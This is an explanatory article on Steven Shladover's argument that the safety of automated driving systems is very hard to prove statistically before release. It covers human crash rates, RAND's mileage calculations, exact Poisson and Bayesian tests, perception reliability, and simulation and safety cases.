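# Steven Shladover's argument that the safety of automated driving is very hard to prove statistically

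## Shladover's argument and the crash rates it rests on

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task while the system is engaged, including steering, braking and monitoring other road users. Its promoters hope that it will crash less often than human drivers do. Steven Shladover, an American transport engineer, argues that nobody can prove before release that it will. Human drivers have fatal crashes so rarely that no practical amount of test driving would show whether an automated system does better, and no known method of checking the software can replace that driving.

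Shladover has worked on road vehicle automation since 1973, when he began his graduate theses on it at MIT, according to the US Transportation Research Board. He helped found the California PATH program (Partners for Advanced Transportation Technology) at the University of California, Berkeley, and managed its mobility research until he retired in November 2017. He presented his argument to general readers in a June 2016 Scientific American article, *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*.

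### Levels of automation

Shladover blames part of the public confusion on words like "driverless" and "autonomous", which journalists and marketers use for very different machines. Engineers mostly use a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 1 the car controls either its speed or its lane position, and at Level 2 it controls both. The driver watches the road at both levels. At Level 3 the driver may look away but has to take over when the system asks. Level 4 needs no human backup but works only under stated conditions. Level 5 would work everywhere, and Shladover did not expect it before 2075.

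The stated conditions make up the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and places for which the makers designed the system. One of Shladover's examples is a car that drives itself only in fair weather, on stretches of freeway mapped down to the signs and lane markings. Narrowing the domain makes the engineering much easier, so he could be pessimistic about Level 5 and still expect Level 4 within a decade. It also complicates any comparison with people, who drive everywhere. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, ask how anyone can fairly compare a specialised commercial fleet with human drivers in general.

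### The argument of 2016

Shladover's reasoning in Scientific American has four steps.

1. Human drivers set a high bar. In the United States in 2011, a fatal crash happened about once in 3.3 million hours of driving, and a crash with an injury about once in 64,000 hours.
2. A machine should at least match that record.
3. Test driving cannot show this in practice. To meet the dangerous situations often enough for a statistically significant result, testers would have to drive "hundreds of millions, if not billions, of miles".
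4. Proof of the software cannot fill the gap. Mathematical methods for proving a program correct exist, but only for very simple programs, and the software that interprets the sensors needs the same scrutiny.

He gives no calculation for the mileage, though the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published figures of the same order that year.

How safe automated vehicles must be compared with human drivers is a judgement about what the public should accept, and Shladover has not always set the same standard. In the article, his minimum is that they be as safe as human drivers. In a set of slides, *Road Vehicle Automation History, Opportunities and Challenges*, Shladover (2015) wanted full automation to be "significantly" safer than today's driving and wondered whether that meant two, five or ten times safer.

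The conclusion depends on both negative claims, because either proving the software and its perception sound or driving the billion miles would be enough to establish safety. It concerns what anyone can know before release. Once a large fleet is in service, the miles accumulate and people can measure its safety from its record. The argument is strongest for deaths. Injury crashes were about 51 times as common as fatal ones in 2011, so evidence about them arrives far sooner.

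None of this implies that any particular automated car is dangerous. Suppose a test fleet has driven a million miles with no fatal crashes. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet as safe as they are would almost certainly have none in a million. But a fleet with ten times the human rate would also have none about 90% of the time. The million miles are therefore too few to show whether the cars are safe or unsafe.

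Shladover also made the stronger claim that the automated vehicles of the time were less safe than people, according to GoAuto's *Hard yards ahead for developers of driverless tech* (2017), an Australian press report of a talk he gave in Brisbane that September. He said their statistics were "nowhere close to what human drivers are doing", based on the distance between "critical events" in Waymo's test reports to California, which are not the same thing as crashes. The claim was about the vehicles of 2017, so better ones could make it out of date without affecting his 2016 argument. Testing can also support such a claim with relatively few miles, because a machine with a hundred times the human rate of fatal crashes would have one about every million miles. It takes enormous mileages, however, to prove that a machine is about as safe as people, or somewhat safer.

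### Human crash rates, in hours and in miles

Shladover's intervals follow from the counts of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA's *2011 Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2012) lists 29,757 fatal crashes and an estimated 1,530,000 injury crashes. The distance driven, from NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2011 Data* (2013), was 2,946 billion miles. The conversion goes like this:

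- 2,946 billion miles ÷ 29,757 fatal crashes ≈ 99 million miles per fatal crash
- 99 million miles ÷ 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.3 million hours
- 2,946 billion miles ÷ 1,530,000 injury crashes ≈ 1.93 million miles per injury crash
- 1.93 million miles ÷ 30 miles per hour ≈ 64,000 hours

The article does not mention a speed, but 30 miles per hour reproduces both of his numbers, so he very probably used that or something close. The figure in miles is more reliable because it doesn't depend on an assumed speed. If he had assumed 40 miles per hour, the 3.3 million hours would have been 2.5 million.

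In his slides of 23 January 2019 for a talk to the MIT Club of Northern California, Shladover gave 3.4 million hours of driving between fatal crashes and 61,400 hours between injury crashes. These figures differ too little from the earlier ones to matter. A car driven day and night without a stop would take about 390 years to reach the first figure and seven years to reach the second. At 30 miles per hour, 3.4 million hours is 102 million miles. Americans drove about 13,900 miles per licensed driver in 2011, and at that pace one driver would need more than 7,000 years to cover the distance between fatal crashes.

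GoAuto's figure for the distance between fatal crashes is too low by a factor of ten. It printed three million kilometres between injury crashes and 15 million between fatal ones, but Shladover's slides give 150 million for fatal crashes. The 2011 counts support the slides, with 99 million miles (about 160 million kilometres) between fatal crashes. GoAuto's figures would also mean that one injury crash in five killed somebody, when the true ratio was nearer one in fifty.

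Shladover's rate is easily confused with the one that officials and newspapers usually quote, because his counts fatal crashes and theirs counts deaths. NHTSA counts a crash as fatal if at least one person, inside or outside a vehicle, dies within 30 days. Some crashes kill more than one person, so deaths outnumber fatal crashes by 8 or 9 percent. The table compares the 2011 data with those in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Each interval is the distance traveled divided by the number of crashes or deaths.

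| United States | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven (miles) | 2,946 billion | 3,294 billion |
| Fatal crashes | 29,757 | 36,297 |
| Miles per fatal crash | 99 million | 91 million |
| Hours per fatal crash, at 30 mph | 3.3 million | 3.0 million |
| Deaths | 32,367 | 39,254 |
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Miles per death | 91 million | 84 million |
| Injury crashes (estimated) | 1,530,000 | 1,676,700 |
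| Miles per injury crash | 1.93 million | 1.96 million |

The two injury estimates come from surveys with different sample designs, so the slight difference between them means little.

Human drivers have since improved. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02. That figure is comparable to the 1.05 for the first half of 2025 rather than to a full-year rate, because the second half of a year is usually worse. Between 2014 and 2025, the annual rate ranged from 1.08 to 1.38, peaking in 2021. Shladover's argument does not depend on which of these years is used, because the human benchmark stays at roughly one death per 70 to 100 million miles.

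The choice between counting crashes and counting vehicles matters more. The national count treats a collision between two cars as one crash, but a company that adds up every fatal crash its cars are in is counting by vehicle. NHTSA lists 43,668 drivers in the fatal crashes of 2011. Dividing the total distance driven that year by that number gives about 67 million miles, or 2.2 million hours, per driver involved, a third less than Shladover's interval. Anyone who compares a fleet's own crashes with his 3.3 million hours is therefore holding the fleet to a higher standard than the average human-driven vehicle meets.

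The national average can also be too lenient a benchmark. It includes drunk drivers, and crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit accounted for 30 percent of deaths in 2024. A machine that only matches the average is therefore less safe than a sober, attentive driver. Death rates also vary by state. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59. A Level 4 system drives only in its own domain, so the sensible benchmark is the human rate on those same roads, which may be well above or below the national rate.

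### California's request for a driving exam

Shladover also rejected a short exam as a substitute for impractically long test drives. A 2012 California law gave the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) until the start of 2015 to adopt rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads and for releasing them to the public. The DMV had no history of regulating complicated technology, and it turned to PATH for advice. Shladover told GoAuto that the state originally wanted an acceptance test comparable to a driver's licensing exam. "We had to tell them, 'Sorry, that's not possible,'" he said. He explained that a test that gave a high level of assurance would be too complex to manage.

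A half-hour licensing exam on skills such as parking and merging works for people partly because the examiner can assume that candidates have spent years learning what children, dogs and rolling balls tend to do. The examiner cannot assume that a machine knows any of this, so its test would have to cover it.

PATH's account from the time is milder than the story told in Brisbane. Nowakowski and Shladover (2014), in *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California*, distinguished "competency", how well the system deals with the world outside the car, from "functional safety", how well it deals with its own faults. They thought performance standards and tests might one day measure competency, but that developing them would take far more effort than the project and the DMV's timetable allowed. Regulators could at most list some minimum behaviours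 and verify that manufacturers had tested for them, which would be "necessary, but by no means sufficient". The car industry already had an international standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, but it assumed a driver who could always take over, and there is no such driver at the higher levels of automation.

They also looked at other ways of certifying safety, including the rail industry's methods and the third-party audits common among European carmakers, and found no clear best model. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but no federal or voluntary standard existed for automated driving.

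In the 2014 account, nobody had the standards or the time to write a test. That is a weaker claim than that no such test could exist, and it is easier to defend. Shladover stayed close to it in his later academic writing. Shladover and Nowakowski (2019) wrote in *Regulatory challenges for road vehicle automation* that without clear standards and testing procedures it was "not yet clear" how a developer, a regulator or a third party could certify safety.

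California wrote its testing rules first, and they did not require anyone to show that the automation was safe. Nowakowski and Shladover explain that failures are expected during testing, so safety on the road depends on the test driver and the vehicle together. The rules therefore required a qualified person in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and $5 million in insurance or a bond. By September 2017, 42 companies held testing permits, and the state had not yet licensed any automated vehicles for public use.

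## Calculations of the miles needed to show that a machine drives more safely

The RAND figures that match Shladover's mileage estimate come from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in April 2016, two months before his article. His 2019 slides cite it. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million automated miles. Sherman (2016) reports in *It's Impossible to Find Out If Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* that Susan Paddock, a RAND statistician, said even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

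### RAND's three questions

Nidhi Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. They asked how many miles a fleet would need to drive to meet each of three demands.

The least demanding test is one in which nobody dies. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be so large that a machine exactly as deadly as human drivers would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

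- Rⁿ = 0.05, where R = 1 − 0.0000000109
- n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide three by the failure rate. For Shladover's measure of one fatal crash per 99 million miles, that gives about 297 million miles. RAND imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach the 275 million. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, 64 million miles would be enough, but a machine with the same fatality rate as human drivers would pass half the time.

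Real cars will eventually kill someone, so 275 million is a lower bound. The second demand is to measure the death rate to within 20%. Chance variation in a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so the precision depends on how many deaths the testers observe:

- deaths needed = (1.96 ÷ 0.20)² ≈ 96
- miles needed = 96 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 8.8 billion

The fleet would take 400 years.

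The third demand comes closest to what the public wants to know, which is whether the machine is safer than people. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. RAND's formula divides that rate by the square of the gap between the two rates, and multiplies by the square of 1.645, the standard value for a one-sided test at 95% confidence:

- n = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ × (1.645 ÷ 0.218 × 10⁸)² ≈ 5 billion miles

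That is about 225 years of driving, and the test would still have only 50% power, meaning that half of the trials would fail to detect a real improvement. Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. Over that distance, the improved machine would kill about 99 people, and human drivers would kill about 124.

Injuries and crashes are far more common, so Kalra and Paddock got much smaller figures for them. The times are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

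| Demand, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to show the rate is no higher than the benchmark | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% improvement shown, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

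The top row is unrealistic for crashes, because Google's test cars had already been in 11. A large fleet could drive the miles in the other rows. Injury rates could be used to estimate death rates if machines had the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers, but nobody can assume this in advance. A car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at 50 miles per hour.

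### How the size of the improvement changes the answer

RAND's best-known figures assume a machine only 20% safer than people. If it were 5% safer, the required distance would be 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the test fleet. For small improvements, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the mileage. Kalra and Paddock also mention a less demanding "non-inferiority" test, which would show only that the machine is no more than slightly worse than people. If the public accepted a margin of 10%, their formula would require about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion for a machine that is really 20% safer.

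Large improvements are much easier to detect, but RAND's formula gives the wrong mileage for them. It approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when testers expect more than 30 failures. For a machine that cuts deaths by 80%, the formula gives 177 million miles at 80% power. The machine would cause an average of 0.4 deaths over that distance, and a bell curve poorly describes a count that is nearly always zero or one. The distance is also too short, because a fleet as deadly as human drivers would cover it without a death about 15% of the time, so even a record of no deaths could not show with 95% confidence that the machine was safer.

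An exact test uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of rare, independent events. The following figures are a calculation made here, not RAND's. The testers fix a mileage and a maximum number of deaths in advance, so that a machine as deadly as people has only a 5% chance of passing. For a machine that is really 80% safer, the options are:

- no deaths in 275 million miles, which it would achieve 55% of the time
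- at most one death in 435 million miles, 75% of the time
- at most two deaths in 578 million miles, 87% of the time

Only the last option has at least 80% power, so the test needs about 580 million miles. Human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths over that distance on average, and the safer machine 1.26. The chance of at most two deaths is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2), where m is the average, and it comes to 5% for 6.3 and 87% for 1.26. The same method gives these results for other improvements:

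| True cut in the death rate | RAND's formula, 80% power | Exact Poisson test (calculated here) | Most deaths allowed | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.3 billion miles | about 13 billion miles | about 120 | about 590 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 | 81 |
| 80% | 177 million | 580 million | 2 | 26 |
| 90% | 70 million | 435 million | 1 | 20 |

Shladover's range is therefore well supported. Showing that a machine is safer than people takes hundreds of millions of miles if it is far safer and billions if it is moderately safer. The test fleet needs centuries only if the improvement is modest, but even 20 years is too long for a test before release.

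### The fleet of 100 cars

The number of years needed depends on the size of the fleet as well as on the statistics. In a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that Kalra and Paddock were asking what could justify mass operation in the first place, and that a small fleet fits that situation. He compared it with aviation, where regulators can see from the record that most large airliners have been safe, but have to judge whether each new type they certify will be one of the rare bad ones.

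Both men are right about their own question. A fleet of 100,000 cars could gather the evidence, but that evidence was meant to justify putting so many cars on the road without drivers in the first place. Keeping a trained driver in each car would be extremely expensive. It would also make the death count harder to interpret, because the drivers would prevent some of the deaths and analysts would have to estimate what the car would have done alone.

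People still cite the RAND report in arguments about cars already in service. The security writer Schneier did so in December 2025, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, while discussing whether to expand their use. The report's formulas also apply to these fleets, but its conclusion that nobody can drive enough miles does not.

### What the calculations assume

All of these figures assume a constant failure rate, which in practice means that the same cars run the same software on the same mix of roads throughout the test. But developers test largely to find faults and fix them, which changes the software.

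The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when sensors misread a scene. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the standard's worked example for automatic emergency braking uses the same no-failure formula as RAND's first question. If the system does something hazardous before completing the required distance, it fails the test, and the developer may have to modify it and start a new test, depending on how severe the event could be.

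Testers also cannot make up for a failed test by simply driving more miles. Suppose they planned to drive 275 million miles without a death, but one occurred, so they extended the test to 435 million miles and allowed one death. With that extension allowed, a machine as deadly as human drivers would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The software changes long before a fleet drives these distances. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts three software versions in Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026. It estimates that the fleet drove about 116 million miles in that period, so no version could have reached 275 million miles in that time.

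Throwing away all the earlier mileage at each update would be too strict, because most updates leave much of the system alone and many make it safer. But the old miles count fully only if there is some other reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) suggest one possible reason in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, may keep the overall failure rate steady while the machine-learned parts change.

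They also tried to extrapolate the trend in 51 months of Waymo's California test data, which included 528 handovers from the automation to the test driver. They fitted models of how software failures become rarer as developers fix faults, and the better models predicted a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next handover. Such forecasts help with planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues warn against using them to certify safety. Certification depends on the forecast for the software after its latest change, and that change may have broken the trend without anyone knowing until the next failure.

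The Poisson calculation also treats failures as independent. Deaths in the same crash are not independent, which is a reason to count fatal crashes rather than deaths. A software fault shared by every car could cause a cluster of crashes on the first day of heavy snow, after millions of uneventful miles in the dry. Test routes therefore have to resemble the roads and weather of later service, since a freeway record is weak evidence of safety on city streets.

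RAND's death benchmark covers all American driving because the report is about cars that can drive everywhere. For a Level 4 system, the required distance depends on the human death rate in the system's own domain. At the 2025 state averages, the no-death test would take about 190 million miles in New Mexico and 530 million in Massachusetts.

Kalra and Paddock admit that they treated the rate for human drivers as known and fixed when it is neither. One year's count only estimates that rate, but with more than 32,000 deaths the random error is about half a percent and hardly matters. Underreporting is a bigger problem. They cite a study suggesting that about 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. The rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles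 improved, so a machine that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now.

Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume the system doesn't change. He defends the calculation as a best case, arguing that if the mileage would be inadequate even with every mile counted, a developer who claims great safety on that mileage is overconfident.

### Limits known from aviation, and the use of prior evidence

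Software engineers had already faced this problem. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of such software because they would require an impractical amount of testing. They found that models of improving reliability did not solve the problem, and they extended their conclusion to fault-tolerant software.

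Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a period of safe operation should add to engineers' existing confidence in a system. For a commercial aircraft with a target of at most one accident in a billion hours, the flying done before certification added almost nothing. By the rule of three, demonstrating that target would take three billion hours without an accident, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. The target for cars is much less extreme, because human drivers have a fatal crash about every 3.3 million hours, some 300 times the rate in the aircraft target. A large fleet of cars can therefore eventually supply evidence that no aircraft maker could.

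RAND's calculation uses only a car's mileage. Zhao, Strigini and their colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because no developer would begin road tests without some grounds for confidence in the car. Their Bayesian method starts with a probability that the car is safe and updates it as the miles accumulate. To avoid wishful thinking, they ask the assessor for only three numbers: a safety goal, the probability that the car already meets it, and a lower limit on any car's failure rate. They then use the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits all three.

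In their example, the goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of RAND's 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds. It does so because a car as deadly as human drivers would get through 69 million miles without a death only 47% of the time. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

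Most of the confidence in the short version therefore predates the test. The advantage also disappears once somebody dies. The most pessimistic assumption is then that a car meeting the goal would be as safe as the floor allows, which in the example is one death per million billion miles. Under that assumption, a single death is strong evidence that the car has not met the goal. To support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely at the start requires 1.15 billion.

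Zhao and colleagues hope that prior confidence can come from backup systems simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They concede that nobody has worked out how to justify confidence as strong as cars would require. Their method can considerably reduce the test miles needed, but only for a developer who has already done much of the work of verifying the system by other means, which Shladover said nobody knew how to do.

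### The case for releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

If proof before release is impossible, one response is to estimate how many people would die while regulators waited for it. Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves did this in 2017 by modeling American road deaths under 500 futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, cars 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future they examined.

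Much of this follows from the assumption that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. The model also leaves out a public backlash after a bad crash, which Kalra thought could halt the industry. She suggested that the right time to introduce the cars was when their safety was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the research.

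The argument is a good reply to anyone who demands near-perfection, but a weaker one to Shladover, whose minimum in 2016 was only that the machine be as safe as people. The model assumes that the cars of 2020 are 10% safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming that would take 51 billion miles, or about 2,300 years for their test fleet. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given safety threshold. A regulator who follows the advice may therefore release a car that is less safe than human drivers. The early users and the people around them would bear that risk, while many of the people saved would be later road users. Strigini lists the ethics of shifting risk between those two groups among the questions that the case for early adoption raises.

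## Engineering doubts about checking the software and its perception

If nobody can drive enough miles before release, the alternative is to examine the system itself and show that it will behave safely. In the fourth step of his argument, Shladover denies that engineers know how to do this for automated driving, and he spends much of his Scientific American article explaining why.

### Proving that the software is correct

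A specification states mathematically what a program must do. A formal proof shows that the program meets it for every possible input, including inputs no tester would think of. In principle, such proofs could replace a lot of test driving. Shladover wrote in 2016 that formal methods existed only for "very simple applications", and that scientists were only beginning to work out how to scale them up.

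Better tools could make that statement outdated, but somebody would still have to write the specification. An engineer can state mathematically that a brake command must reach the brakes within a certain time, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels and laser reflections. Developers therefore train a network on examples instead of writing a rule. A proof might show that the car keeps a safe distance from every object it has detected, but not that it has detected everything in the road.

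Shladover also cited as evidence that software verification and validation account for half the cost of a new commercial or military aircraft, presumably meaning its development cost. He gave no source for the figure. He considered aircraft software simpler than driving software because an autopilot rarely has to deal with more than one or two other aircraft and has tens of seconds to decide what to do. A car has to track dozens of vehicles and obstacles, and he thought a software delay of a tenth of a second would probably be hazardous.

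The software has to be right about many more things at once, which is a stronger reason for doubt than how quickly it must react. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 10 feet in a tenth of a second, which matters in an emergency, but human drivers usually take a second or more to react and mostly avoid crashing by anticipating trouble.

In his slides of January 2019, Shladover tried to put a number on the difference. He scored how much harder driving is than flying a commercial aircraft on autopilot, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

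| Measure, with his value for cars | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Targets each vehicle must track (about 10) | 1 |
| Vehicles a region must monitor (about a million) | 4 |
| Accuracy of distance measurements (about 10 cm) | 3 |
| Accuracy of speed measurements (about 1 m/s) | 1 |
| Time to respond to an emergency (about 0.1 s) | 2 |
| Acceptable cost per vehicle (about $3,000) | 3 |
| Annual production (about a million systems) | −4 |
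| Total | 10 |

Shladover's table is a reasonable illustration of why experience with autopilots does not carry over to cars, but it doesn't measure how much harder driving is. Adding orders of magnitude amounts to multiplying the factors, so the total of ten would make driving ten billion times harder. But no unit of difficulty covers centimetres, seconds and dollars, and measuring distance a thousand times more accurately need not take a thousand times the work. The total also depends on which rows Shladover chose to include. A self-contained car doesn't need anyone to monitor a million vehicles in its region, and without that row the total falls to six. A row for the required reliability would lower it further, because aircraft have the stricter target.

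### How reliable perception has to be

The same slides contain a more useful estimate, of how rarely a car may fail to notice something. Shladover assumed that a car meets one new object per second, and that one missed object causes a fatal crash. To match human drivers, it could miss one object in 3.4 million hours:

- 3.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 12 billion objects
- 1 miss in 12 billion ≈ a success rate of 99.99999999%

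In a dense city, with perhaps ten objects a second, the success rate would need one more nine.

The weak assumption is that every missed object leads to a fatal crash. Most objects near a car are not in its path, and many of those in its path will move away or do little damage. If one miss in a thousand led to a fatal crash, the car could miss one object in 12 million, which would make the requirement a thousand times less strict. However, the acceptable risk of a fatal crash must also cover crashes that perception doesn't cause. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, suggest reserving between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk for perception, which would make the requirement two to ten times stricter.

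A car's software also has more than one chance to detect each object. Suppose it checks the scene ten times a second for three seconds, and each check has a 50% chance of missing a pedestrian, which is terrible performance. If the misses were independent, the probability that all 30 checks fail would be 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion. Four more checks would bring the probability below Shladover's one in 12 billion.

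But successive images are not independent. A pedestrian whom the network fails to recognise in one image, because of dark clothing or an unusual posture, will look much the same a tenth of a second later. Gottschalk and colleagues assumed in their estimates that images taken less than a metre apart are probably highly correlated, and that little correlation remains after ten metres. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 40 metres in three seconds. If it gets one independent look every ten metres, and each look fails half the time, all four looks would fail one time in 16.

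Using several detectors raises the same problem. Two independent detectors that each miss one object in 100,000 would both miss the same object only once in 10 billion, which is close to Shladover's target. They would also need far less testing. The method of Gottschalk and colleagues requires about 30 billion objects without a miss to show a miss rate of one in 10 billion with 95% confidence, but only about 370,000 objects per detector if the two are tested separately.

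Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks fail independently. They trained networks to classify handwritten characters and small photographs, varying the training data, the design and the starting values. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.60. If p is each detector's miss rate and r is the correlation, the chance that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p). With p at one in 100,000 and r at 0.60, both would miss about one object in 167,000, so the second detector would hardly help.

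A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero, but in these early experiments it also made the individual networks worse. Feeding the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the networks were still far from independent. These were toy problems, and the correlation between a camera and a laser scanner on a real road may be very different. The experiments do show that a developer has to measure independence rather than assume it. Measuring it for very rare errors also takes a lot of data.

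The perception requirement is therefore somewhere between Shladover's ten nines and a much lower figure, and nobody can work out where by reasoning alone. His figure is best read as an upper limit, for a car that gets only one chance to perceive a hazard correctly.

Shladover also argued that cars could not rely on the "brute-force redundancy" of aircraft, because cars have to be affordable to the public. That applies to private cars, but Waymo owns its driverless vehicles and earns fares from them all day, so it can spend more on sensors than a family would.

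### Missed hazards and false alarms

Shladover asked for a system that misses almost no real hazards (false negatives) and extremely rarely treats harmless objects as hazards (false positives). A car could avoid missing hazards by braking for every shadow and plastic bag, but this would annoy passengers, and drivers behind might run into it.

For a given detector, reducing missed hazards usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. The software gives each object a score and reacts if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it react to more pedestrians, but also to more plastic bags. At one object per second, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would mean unnecessary braking about every 2 hours and 45 minutes. Better sensors and training can reduce both kinds of error at once.

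False alarms are more dangerous at higher speeds. Shladover expected low-speed shuttles to be among the first driverless vehicles partly because braking unnecessarily would annoy their passengers without hurting anyone. On a freeway, the same error could cause a crash.

An automated car must also identify what it detects and predict where it will go. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road near Phoenix. According to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024), the car's system classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and finally as a bicycle, and could not predict her path. The automatic braking was disengaged and the safety driver braked too late. This was not a miss in the sense of Shladover's calculation, because the system did detect her.

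### Machine learning and identical cars

Shladover did not think machine learning would solve the verification problem. He called the technique "nondeterministic" and predicted that two identical cars would behave very differently after a year in different traffic.

This would be true of cars that each kept learning from their own driving, but Waymo's recall filings describe a different arrangement. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a fault to one software release that all 3,067 affected vehicles had received, and said that its vehicles get the latest release. Such a company trains its networks centrally and sends out the result. Two cars may run different versions for a few days during an update, but their software does not keep diverging for a year. A trained network whose values no longer change is also close to deterministic, meaning that the same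 input gives nearly the same output.

Shladover's specific prediction was therefore wrong about this fleet, but a related worry remains. Nobody can tell from a network's millions of values how it will respond to an unfamiliar scene. Brookings cites experiments in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a vision system classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Retraining a network to improve one behavior can change another. And because every car runs the same software, a fault that would affect only one car under Shladover's assumption affects the whole fleet.

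### Simulation, scenario tests and safety cases

Developers think they can find evidence of safety without a complete proof or a billion miles of driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists three types of testing: simulation, closed courses and public roads. In simulation or on a closed course, testers can stage a child running out from behind a van a thousand times, with small changes in speed, distance and light, while on public roads they might wait years to see it once. Shladover said in 2016 that the German government and industry had just begun a large project to find alternatives to simply driving more miles.

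In his 2019 slides, Shladover raises the problem of validating the simulation. It has to reproduce what the sensors would pick up and how other road users would react to the car. To estimate a crash rate, it also has to include situations, especially dangerous ones, as often as they occur on real roads. Developers can check simulations of common events against recorded driving, but there are few recordings of rare fatal events, so the shortage of data that made road testing impractical also makes the simulation hard to validate.

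Simulation is much better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. If a car hits a simulated child, its engineers have probably found a real problem at almost no cost. If it passes 10,000 scenarios, they know how it handles those scenarios and very similar ones. Mileage also remains part of the standards, since the worked example in ISO 21448 that Betschinske and colleagues discuss still relies on a distance driven without failure.

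A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It combines simulations, track tests, road tests, analysis of component failures, and limits on where the car may drive. Waymo describes its crash statistics, which run to June 2026, as "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness by the methods in its safety case. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this approach, which is guided by the "avoidance of unreasonable risk" and includes monitoring after release.

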